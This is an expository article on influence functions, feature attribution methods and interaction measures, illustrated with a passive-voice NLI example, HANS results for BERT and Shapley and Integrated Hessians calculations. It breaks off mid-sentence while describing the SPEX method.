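# Influence functions and feature interactions: what training examples can and cannot explain about a model's prediction

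## When a prediction depends on several words at once

An influence function helps explain a machine-learning model's prediction using the model's training data. It estimates, without retraining the model, how the prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Estimates for the whole training set can then be used to rank the examples by their effect on the prediction. A more familiar way to explain a prediction about a text is to score each word's importance. But some predictions depend on how several words combine, and separate word scores offer no obvious way to represent a combination, so some researchers in natural language processing have turned to influence functions.

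Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, illustrate the problem with two sentences:

> Premise: The manager was encouraged by the secretary.
>
> Hypothesis: The secretary encouraged the manager.

In natural language inference (NLI), the model has to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is.

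The correct answer here is yes, but it depends on two properties of the premise together. The premise is in the passive voice, but so is "The secretary was encouraged by the manager", which does not entail the hypothesis. The premise also names the two people in the opposite order from the hypothesis, but so does "The manager encouraged the secretary", which does not entail it either. The two properties together make the answer yes because the passive swaps who acts and who is acted on, and the reversed order swaps them back.

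### Two models that agree on one sentence pair

A little notation makes this exact. Keep the hypothesis fixed and vary the premise. Let $a = +1$ if the premise is active and $a = -1$ if it is passive. Let $b = +1$ if the premise names the two people in the same order as the hypothesis and $b = -1$ if it reverses them. Write the correct label as $+1$ for "entailed" and $-1$ for "not entailed". There are four possible pairs, all with the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager":

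| Premise | $a$ | $b$ | Correct label | $ab$ | $-(a+b)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secretary encouraged the manager. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| The manager encouraged the secretary. | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The secretary was encouraged by the manager. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The manager was encouraged by the secretary. | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The correct label in every row is the product $ab$, and we call $f = ab$ the product model. The last column is for a second model, $f = -(a+b)/2$, which we call the adding model. In this model, a passive premise and reversed names each add half a point towards "entailed", while an active premise and names in their original order each subtract half a point.

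The adding model is a terrible model of entailment. It fails to classify two of the pairs, and it outputs "not entailed" when the premise and hypothesis are the same sentence. But on the pair from Han and colleagues, where $a = b = -1$, it outputs $+1$, as the product model does, so you can't tell from that output alone which of the two models produced it.

The reasons for the output still differ. In the adding model, the passive voice contributes half a point whatever the order of the names, but in the product model its contribution depends on that order, $b$. When the names are reversed, changing the premise from passive to active lowers the output from $+1$ to $-1$, but when they are in their original order, the same change raises it from $-1$ to $+1$.

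Could a cleverer choice of weights rescue the adding approach? No. Suppose some model has the form $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, with any functions $g$ and $h$ at all. Then

$$f(+1,+1) + f(-1,-1) = f(+1,-1) + f(-1,+1),$$

because both sides equal $g(+1) + g(-1) + h(+1) + h(-1)$. The correct labels make the left side $2$ and the right side $-2$. Moving the cut-off between "entailed" and "not entailed" does not help either, since the two entailed pairs would both have to score above it and the other two below it, and then the two sums could not be equal.

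### What counts as an interaction

The voice of the premise and the order of the names are input features, which are parts or properties of the input that a prediction may depend on. A feature can also be a single word or a span of words. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) describes two features as interacting when the effect of one on the outcome depends on the state of the other. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, formally define a function as containing an interaction among a set of features if it does not equal any sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of the set. For two features, this means that $f$ is not a function of one plus a function of the other, which the argument above showed for $ab$. An effect that a feature has without interacting is a main effect. The adding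 model consists only of two main effects.

The definition extends to larger sets of features. Adding "not" to the premise ("The manager was not encouraged by the secretary") makes the correct label "not entailed" in all four rows. Voice and order together determine the label only when "not" is absent, so the three features interact as a group.

Whether a function contains an interaction depends on how the input is described and which output is studied, so a claim that a language model "uses an interaction" is incomplete unless it specifies both. If we replace $a$ and $b$ with the single feature "the same person does the encouraging in both sentences", the product model has one main effect and no interaction. Tsang and colleagues take $f$ to be a logit, the raw score for a class before the model converts scores into probabilities. That conversion is nonlinear, so effects that add up in the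 logits generally do not add up in the probabilities.

### Explaining by words and explaining by examples

The query, which some authors call the test input, is the input whose prediction we want to explain. In the running example, it is the pair with $a = b = -1$. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes both feature attribution and training-data attribution. Feature attribution scores each feature of the query for its effect on the output. A saliency map displays these scores over a text, with high-scoring words in stronger colour. Training-data attribution scores each training example for its effect on the output for the same query. Influence functions are a form of training-data attribution, and an influential example is a training example with a large positive or negative score.

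Feature attribution usually assigns one score to each token, which is a word or word fragment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates the limit of this approach with a fact-checking example. A claim and a piece of evidence both contain the name "Rodney", and the match between the two mentions supports the verdict. High scores on both mentions would show that each one matters, but not that the match between them matters. Sun therefore distinguishes explanations that score single tokens from those that score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans.

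Both kinds of attribution are normally post-hoc, meaning that people apply them to a finished model that wasn't designed to be readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, and lists explanation by example among the post-hoc methods. He notes that post-hoc explanations can be useful without making the model's mechanism clear, which leaves open whether a given explanation is true of the model.

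Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the field's term "faithful" for an explanation that accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people. In the running example, "The passive and the reversed order cancel each other" is a plausible explanation of the output $+1$, because a competent reader would justify the answer that way. It is faithful to the product model but false of the adding model. The faithful explanation for the adding model is "The passive added a half and so did the reversed order", even though that is an odd thing to say about English.

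Jacovi and Goldberg also note that the use of saliency maps assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They don't endorse this assumption, and the product model violates it by construction. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong about a model somewhere. That seems sensible for real language models, though in an example with four possible inputs we can require an explanation to be completely faithful.

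### How NLI became the test case

Much of the argument about influence functions and interactions draws on NLI because researchers already knew, in some detail, how models go wrong on it. The main training set is the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced. It has about 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training, with premises from ten genres of American English, among them fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses for it: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. (The running example merges the last two into "not entailed".)

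People who write thousands of such sentences fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, this classifier ought to do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It reached 67% on SNLI, an older corpus of image captions built in the same way, and about 53% on MNLI. Workers had tended to write contradictions with words like "nobody" and "never", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts. From here on, an artifact is a regularity in the training data that predicts the label without being a sound reason for it. An artifact can exist even when every individual example is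 correct, because it comes from the proportions of the whole set.

One of their counts is relevant to the example of the manager and the secretary. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones, and they report similar trends in MNLI. Lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, was therefore a strong clue to entailment.

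McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether models had learned this clue. In the MNLI training set they found 2,158 examples that fit the rule "if every hypothesis word is in the premise, answer entailment", and 261 that break it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule. They then built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it fail half the time. It contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 types of template, and in every pair the premise contains all the hypothesis words. The query about the manager and the secretary is a HANS pair.

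They tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art for the task. Three of the four rows in the table above correspond to HANS templates, and BERT's accuracy on them was stark:

- 100% on passives with reversed names, where the correct answer is "entailed";
- 0% on passives with the names in their original order, where it is "not entailed";
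- 0% on active sentences with the names swapped, where it is also "not entailed".

The remaining row, identical sentences, was included only to check whether human participants were paying attention. BERT's answers match neither the product model nor the adding model. They look like the answers of a model that relies on overlap alone, which would output "entailed" every time because overlap is complete in all four rows. Such a model would also be right on the query, but for a different reason from the other two. The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain BERT's answers, since three linguists who judged a sample of HANS averaged 97%, and crowd workers averaged 76%, with errors spread evenly over the two labels.

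A follow-up experiment links the failure to the training data. McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-like pairs, and most did very well on HANS. But when they left entailed passives out of the new pairs, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives. The new pairs still included many passives labeled "not entailed", and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. If so, the new data had replaced a crude rule about overlap with a crude main effect of $a$, and the model still lacked the interaction.

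Models of this type still have the overlap problem. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT-base with ordinary training scores 84.61% on MNLI but 9.53% on the HANS overlap pairs whose correct label is "not entailed". The margin on the HANS figure is about as large as the figure itself. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these results are not evidence about today's large language models.

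### Four views

Researchers can take four positions on how to explain a prediction like the one about the manager and the secretary. Han and colleagues favour using training examples. They argue that saliency maps can highlight only individual words and so must fail where words or spans interact. Tsang and colleagues measure interactions within the input directly, scoring groups of features as well as single ones. Zhang and colleagues want to bring feature attribution and training-data attribution together, because both use the same techniques and each could borrow from the other. One can also doubt that influence scores reveal the features a model uses, since Han and colleagues themselves say that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

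## What scores for single words and spans leave out

We can easily check Han and colleagues' objection to saliency maps by hand, using the product model and the adding model. Both give the same output for the query, so we can see whether their scores differ.

The methods below need slopes as well as outputs, so we let $a$ and $b$ take any value between $-1$ and $+1$, although the values in between don't correspond to real sentences. Explanations of real text models also rely on inputs that don't correspond to real text. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and most such lists don't match any word.

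### Three ways to score a feature

Gradient times input multiplies the value of each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

A token's gradient-times-input score is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient. In the product model, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is $-1$ at the query, so voice scores $(-1)(-1) = 1$. Order also scores $1$. In the adding model, both slopes are $-\tfrac12$, so voice and order each score $\tfrac12$.

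The raw scores rightly differ, because changing the voice alone lowers the output by 2 in the product model and by 1 in the adding model. But if a saliency map rescales the scores to sum to one, both models get $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The raw scores don't reveal the interaction either, since the model $f = -a - b - 1$ outputs $+1$ on the query and scores $1$ and $1$, like the product model, but has no interaction.

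A slope can be close to zero where a model is already confident, even for the words that made it confident. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the query $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

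The baseline $(0,0)$ is halfway between active and passive and halfway between the two orders. At a fraction $t$ of the way from this baseline to the query, $a = b = -t$. The slope of the product model with respect to $a$ is then $-t$, which averages $-\tfrac12$ over the line. Multiplying by $-1$, the change in $a$, gives voice a score of $\tfrac12$. In the adding model the slope is $-\tfrac12$ everywhere, so voice also scores $\tfrac12$. Order gets the same score as voice in each model, so with this baseline the two models have identical scores without any rescaling.

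Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the $n$ players are the features in a set $N$. The winnings $v(S)$ are the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from the query and the others vary at random. A feature's score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

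which is the amount that fixing the feature adds to the average output, averaged over every order in which one could fix the features one by one. SHAP is the best-known explanation method built on this formula. With the four inputs of the running example equally likely, the winnings are:

| Features fixed at the query's values | Product model | Adding model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Voice only | 0 | ½ |
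| Order only | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the product model, fixing the voice first adds nothing and fixing it after the order adds 1, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac12$. In the adding model, fixing the voice adds $\tfrac12$ either way. The voice and the order again each score $\tfrac12$ in both models.

### Where the interaction goes

The middle rows of the table separate the two models, and the averaging then throws the difference away. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the general rule. If $v$ is a sum of single-feature effects and interaction terms $\epsilon$, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

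$$\phi_1 = v(\{1\}) + \tfrac12\sum_{i}\epsilon_{1i} + \tfrac13\sum_{i,j}\epsilon_{1ij} + \dots$$

A feature's score is its own effect plus half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. In the product model, the voice has no effect of its own and gets half of an interaction of size 1. In the adding model, it has an effect of $\tfrac12$ and no interaction. Its score is $\tfrac12$ in both models, so you can't tell from the score how much comes from the voice's own effect and how much from interactions.

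Nor would a cleverer formula of the same kind help. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give careful proofs that integrated gradients has two properties that many people want from a scoring method. It is complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the output on the query and the output on the baseline. It also preserves symmetry, so two features that play the same role in the model, with equal values in the query and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores. In each of our models, swapping $a$ and $b$ changes nothing. Symmetry therefore makes the two scores equal, completeness makes them sum to 1, and any method with both properties has to return $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ for both models. (The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients was unique in certain respects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic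 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples, but nothing here depends on uniqueness.)

Changing the baseline can separate the two models, but the scores can still mislead. Suppose we start from $(+1,+1)$, the pair in which the premise and the hypothesis are the same sentence. Integrated gradients then gives the adding model $1$ and $1$ but the product model $0$ and $0$, because the product model's output is $+1$ at both ends of the line. A model that outputs $+1$ for every input would also score $0$ and $0$, so someone reading the product model's zeros would conclude that voice and order don't matter, when changing either one reverses the model's answer.

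The problem is general. Given any model's integrated-gradients scores $\phi_i$ for a query $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the function

$$g(z) = f(x') + \sum_i \phi_i\,\frac{z_i - x'_i}{x_i - x'_i}$$

has the same scores and the same output on the query and on the baseline, and it has no interactions. (Leave out any feature for which $x_i = x'_i$, since its score is zero anyway.) A similar construction works for Shapley values. So whatever the scores are, a purely additive model could have produced them.

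When features are correlated, Shapley values can also give credit to a feature the model ignores. *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains that the kind of interaction Shapley values have to share out depends on how one defines $v$. Some versions of SHAP draw the unfixed features from the values that normally accompany the fixed ones, instead of varying them freely. With these versions, if passive premises in the training data always have reversed names and active premises never do, fixing the order reveals the voice. For a model $f = -a$ that uses only the voice, order and voice then each get $\tfrac12$. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergy, where features have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, from redundancy, where they carry the same information, and shows that Shapley values mix the two.

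### Scoring spans instead of words

One remedy is to score a whole phrase as one unit and compare that score with the effects of its parts. If we treat voice and order as a single player, that player gets a score of 1 in both models, because fixing both features adds 1. That score alone doesn't distinguish the models, but fixing the features separately adds $0 + 0$ in the product model and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12$ in the adding model. Methods that score pairs of features, such as the SHAP interaction values of *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), build on this sort of comparison.

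It works only if the unit contains everything that interacts, and in NLI the interacting words are often in different sentences. This has been hard to see in the running example because the single variable $b$ compares the order of the names in the premise with their order in the hypothesis. To separate the two sentences, let $p = +1$ if the premise names the secretary first and $-1$ if it names the manager first, and let $q$ be the same for the hypothesis, which stays in the active voice. Then $b = pq$ and the correct label is the three-way product $apq$. For the query, $a = -1$, $p = -1$ and $q = +1$.

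With all eight combinations equally likely, each of the three features gets a Shapley value of $\tfrac13$. If we score the entire premise as one span, it covers $a$ and $p$. With those two fixed and $q$ left to vary, the average output is 0, the same as when only $a$ or only $p$ is fixed. Comparing the span with its parts therefore suggests that nothing in the premise interacts. The premise and the hypothesis each get a score of $\tfrac12$. The premise contains no span longer than this one, and a span covering both sentences would only show that the model's answer depends on its input.

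*Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) pairs the hypothesis "A man ordered a book" with two premises, "John ordered a book from amazon" and "Mary ordered a book from amazon". The larger of the paper's two trained models correctly predicted entailment for John and contradiction for Mary. The answer depends on how the name in the premise relates to "man" in the hypothesis. If we put the premise directly before the hypothesis, the shortest span containing both "John" and "man" is eight words long and includes "amazon".

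Ghaeini and colleagues got around this by scoring pairs of words. The models were versions of ESIM, a recurrent network that computes a similarity $e_{ij}$ between each premise word $i$ and each hypothesis word $j$ before making its prediction. To score a pair, they measured how strongly the score of the decision responds to its similarity, $|\partial S/\partial e_{ij}|$. For the larger model, the important alignments were those of "John" and "Mary" with "man". The smaller model, which answered "neutral" both times, depended mostly on the alignment of "ordered" in the premise with "ordered" in the hypothesis. The similarities looked much alike in the two models, and the difference showed clearly only in the derivatives.

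This is a persuasive demonstration that a pair of words can be the right unit, but it uses only a few chosen examples and doesn't test faithfulness. The method also requires a model that computes its alignments in one identifiable place, whereas BERT has attention in every layer and no single table of alignments to differentiate.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, even if we ignore interactions, widely used scores can fail to show how the output changes when one feature moves a little. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

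The theorem has two further conditions. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of the query that we are asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich: for each local behaviour in question, it must contain models that behave that way near the query and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition. Now take any rule that uses the scores alone to decide between two local behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Call its success rate on models with one behaviour its sensitivity and its success rate on models with the other its specificity, in each case for the least favourable model. Then

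$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin does equally well.

To see why, suppose a model $f$ has one feature, with baseline 0 and query 1, and that $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, whether $f$ rises steadily to 1 or overshoots and is falling when it reaches the query. The proof extends this idea by changing a model far from the query, which can produce any score without affecting the model's behaviour near the query. A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero show that the feature is irrelevant.

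A worst-case theorem does not show how often this happens in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

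The theorem has less to do with interactions than its title might suggest, because the models its proof constructs are sums of one-feature functions. They contain no interactions, and the scores mislead anyway. The theorem also assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it doesn't apply to voice and order as two-valued features. It doesn't cover gradient times input either, because that method isn't complete. Its scores for the product model sum to 2, while the output differs from the baseline by 1. For small enough changes, the plain gradient provably gives the right answer about sensitivity.

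Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations. They estimate that about 20,000 are needed to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model with a known limit on its steepness responds to a small change in ten features. In the running example, four evaluations are enough, because the outputs on the four premises identify each model completely. The scores are computed from those same outputs but do not identify each model completely.

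A more recent impossibility claim deserves less weight. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that no ranking of collinear features, meaning features that rise and fall together, can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides every pair, which is unrelated to whether scores sum to the output. The central proof takes four lines. If one trained model relies more on the first feature and a retrained one relies more on the second, a single fixed ranking must be wrong about one of the models.

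That is correct, and it matters to anyone who treats a feature ranking as a fact about the data. Words that usually occur together may well behave this way. But the result concerns overall rankings across retrained models, whereas we want to explain one prediction of one model. The work is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked its theorems with the proof assistant Lean, which verifies that the theorems follow from their assumptions but not that the assumptions fit real models. They also misdescribe the earlier theorem, writing that Bilodeau and colleagues prove completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

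### Finding the words without finding the rule

None of this shows how well word scores do the more modest job of identifying the words that matter. Testing that requires a model for which we already know which words matter. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made such models by planting shortcuts in the training data. They started with short movie-review sentences, full movie reviews, and Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as toxic or harmless. To each of these three datasets they added enough synthetic examples to make it 20% larger. Each synthetic example was an existing text with made-up tokens inserted and a label that depended only on those tokens.

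In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, a token determined the label only if a further special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first, so neither token predicted it alone. Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens from the multi-token rules into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat a lone token as a clue.

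They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and checked that both had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the planted rule could give the answer, these models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Then they ranked the tokens in each test text by their scores and measured precision, the share of planted tokens ranked first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair). The table gives the range over the three sets of texts.

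| Scoring method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

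(The length of the gradient is the size of the slope vector for a token, without its sign. LIME hides random words of the text many times over and fits an additive model to the outputs.)

Scores for single words can identify words that interact. The ordered pair is an interaction by construction, and the length of the gradient found both of its tokens in BERT almost every time. But a method that works on one model may not work on another. Gradient length found only about half of the planted pair in the LSTM, and gradient times input did well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. Small choices also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision to about 0.4, and using BERT's mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients raised that method's precision on ordered pairs to between 0.47 and 0.71. All of these figures come from one training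 run per model.

But even a map with a precision of 1.00 doesn't show what rule the model follows. Suppose a map highlights both A and B. The model may depend on their order, or on both being present, or it may add up a contribution from each. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that such scores don't reveal interactions between input features. The map does provide a short list of words to experiment on. Someone could find the rule by swapping A and B and seeing the prediction reverse, but the scores alone would not have revealed it.

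Methods for current language models have improved these scores, but they still score words or spans one at a time. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by how far a small change to its embedding could shift a chosen aspect of the prediction: the logit of a particular next word, the whole distribution over next words, or the model's confidence. Each type of score takes a single backward pass through the network. Liu and colleagues tested the scores by blanking out the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in 1,000 passages and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They did this for six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English.

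In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best new score beat the better of gradient times input and integrated gradients by a statistically significant margin. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won the other. The margins are often small. On last-word prediction with the smallest LLaMA model, the summary score was $-1.32$ for the best new method, $-1.28$ for gradient times input and $-0.26$ for blanking tokens at random, where more negative is better. The models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, much larger than BERT but small for 2026.

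Blanking out tokens is a fair way to test whether a method has found the right ones, but it reveals little about whether the method has represented how they combine. Setting both $a$ and $b$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 in both the product model and the adding model. Liu and colleagues also list as a limitation that their scores treat the network as linear around the input, and a linear function has no interactions. In one of their examples, the prediction "conservative" traces back to the two tokens of "the South". The scores don't show whether the model treated them as a phrase or as two separate hints, so the reader has to infer it.

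### The narrower question that word scores answer

Defenders of word scores can accept nearly all of this and reply that the scores are meant to show which parts of an input the output depends on, not to describe the model's rule. People debugging a classifier often need to know just which parts matter. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of words partly because these are a prominent way for text classifiers to fail. Models for detecting toxic comments have relied too heavily on words that name an identity, and NLI models on negation. In such cases the prediction depends mostly on one word, so a word score misses little interaction, and a developer who sees "nobody" highlighted in a hypothesis knows what to look for in the training data.

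This seems right to me for single words, but someone has to check the scoring method on the model being studied, because the method that is nearly perfect for BERT can miss most single-token shortcuts in an LSTM.

 That happened on the toxic comments, where the length of the gradient put the planted token first only 37% of the time.

The reply is weaker for rules that aren't tied to particular words. Bastings and colleagues left syntactic cues and lexical overlap out of their experiment because they doubted that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. They cite Han and colleagues on whether word scores may not be enough for such artifacts. BERT's errors on HANS are of this kind. A perfectly accurate map for a model that relies on overlap alone might colour all of the shared words, but so might a map for a model that had understood the sentence.

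## Measuring interactions in the input itself

Word scores lose the difference between the product model and the adding model, but the outputs that went into those scores still contain it. As in the Shapley calculation, let $v$ be the model's average output when we know only the features in brackets, with $v(\varnothing)$ for none. The pairwise effect is

$$v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing).$$

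The interaction is what the voice adds when we know the order, $v(ab) - v(b)$, minus what it adds when we know nothing, $v(a) - v(\varnothing)$. With the values we already have, this difference is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for the product model and $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + 0 = 0$ for the adding model.

### The case for leaving the training data out

This approach explains a prediction without using any training data. An interaction is a property of the function that turns inputs into outputs, which is fixed by the parameters once training is over. If two different training sets had produced the same parameters, the model would combine voice and order in the same way in both cases, although the two sets might give very different rankings of influential examples. Training examples can therefore be only indirect evidence about an interaction, which we can measure by changing the query.

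McCoy and colleagues' results on HANS show how much a few changed queries can settle. On the three kinds of pair from the running example that they tested, BERT answered "entailed" practically every time. If it also answers "entailed" when the two sentences are identical, as one would expect, its four decisions are all $+1$ and the pairwise effect is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$. So BERT's decision doesn't depend on how voice and order combine, and nobody had to look at a training example to find that out. (Its logits could still contain an interaction too small to change the decision.)

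The approach also works for commercial models whose training data is secret, since it needs only outputs. Its results are easy to check, because interactions measured on some changed queries imply predictions about others, which one can then run. The case for this approach is strong when the question is only whether a model uses an interaction. It is harder to apply to long inputs, where nobody knows in advance which features to change.

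### More than two features

With more features, the effect of a pair can depend on which other features we know. When we split the order of the names into $p$ for the premise and $q$ for the hypothesis, the correct label became $apq$. The pairwise effect of $a$ and $p$ is 0 if we don't know $q$ and 1 if we do.

The general formula, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) give it in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, measures the joint effect of a set $S$ when we already know the features in another set $T$:

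$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

An interaction index averages this over the possible sets $T$. The Shapley interaction index uses the weights

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T),$$

which reduce to those of the ordinary Shapley value when $S$ has one member. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every $T$ equal weight. In the three-feature example, both indices give each pair $\tfrac12$, halfway between 0 and 1, and give the triple 1.

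Pair scores alone therefore have the same problem as word scores. A model with three separate pairwise interactions of $\tfrac12$ and no three-way interaction would have the same pair scores as $apq$.

Computing the exact index requires the model's output on every subset of the features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. The pair about the manager and the secretary has 12 words and so 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, but 20 words have over a million.

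### Integrated Hessians

For a model with accessible gradients, calculus can replace the subsets. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients to its own scores, to find how much feature $j$ contributed to the score of feature $i$. For two different features, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

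They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives, taken here with respect to the input. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the interaction between voice and order is $\Gamma_{ab} = \tfrac14$ in the product model and 0 in the adding model. With the pair of identical sentences as the baseline, integrated gradients gave two zeros for the product model. Integrated Hessians gives $\Gamma_{ab} = 1$ there, so it detects the interaction. Janizek and colleagues make the same point with a network that computes "one or the other but not both", which has the structure of the product model.

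The score $\Gamma_{ii}$ can be non-zero even when feature $i$ has no effect on its own. In the product model with baseline $(0,0)$, each of these scores is $\tfrac14$, yet neither feature has any effect while the other stays at its baseline. Care is therefore needed when interpreting them as main effects, as Janizek and colleagues do, meaning what remains of each feature's score after subtracting its interactions. A non-zero $\Gamma_{ij}$ between different features does show an interaction, because the mixed derivative of an additive function is zero everywhere.

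Many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. To get around this, Janizek and colleagues replace the network's kinked activation function with a smooth approximation, without retraining. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, they estimated that even a sampling approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours, while their own method remained practical.

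Their text example is "this movie was not bad". A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, correctly classified it as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified it as negative and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The example illustrates well what scores for individual words miss, but the method measures only pairs and requires access to more than a model's outputs.

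### Searching long inputs with SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding interactions of any size in inputs with up to about a thousand features. The method relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few interactions have much effect.

1. Divide the input into features, such as words or sentences, and replace some of them with a placeholder token. Record the output as one number. For a classifier this is the logit of a class, and for a model that writes answers it measures how likely the original answer still is.

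2. Treat that number as a function of the mask $m$, where $m_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is still there and $0$ if a placeholder has replaced it. Any such function has a Fourier transform

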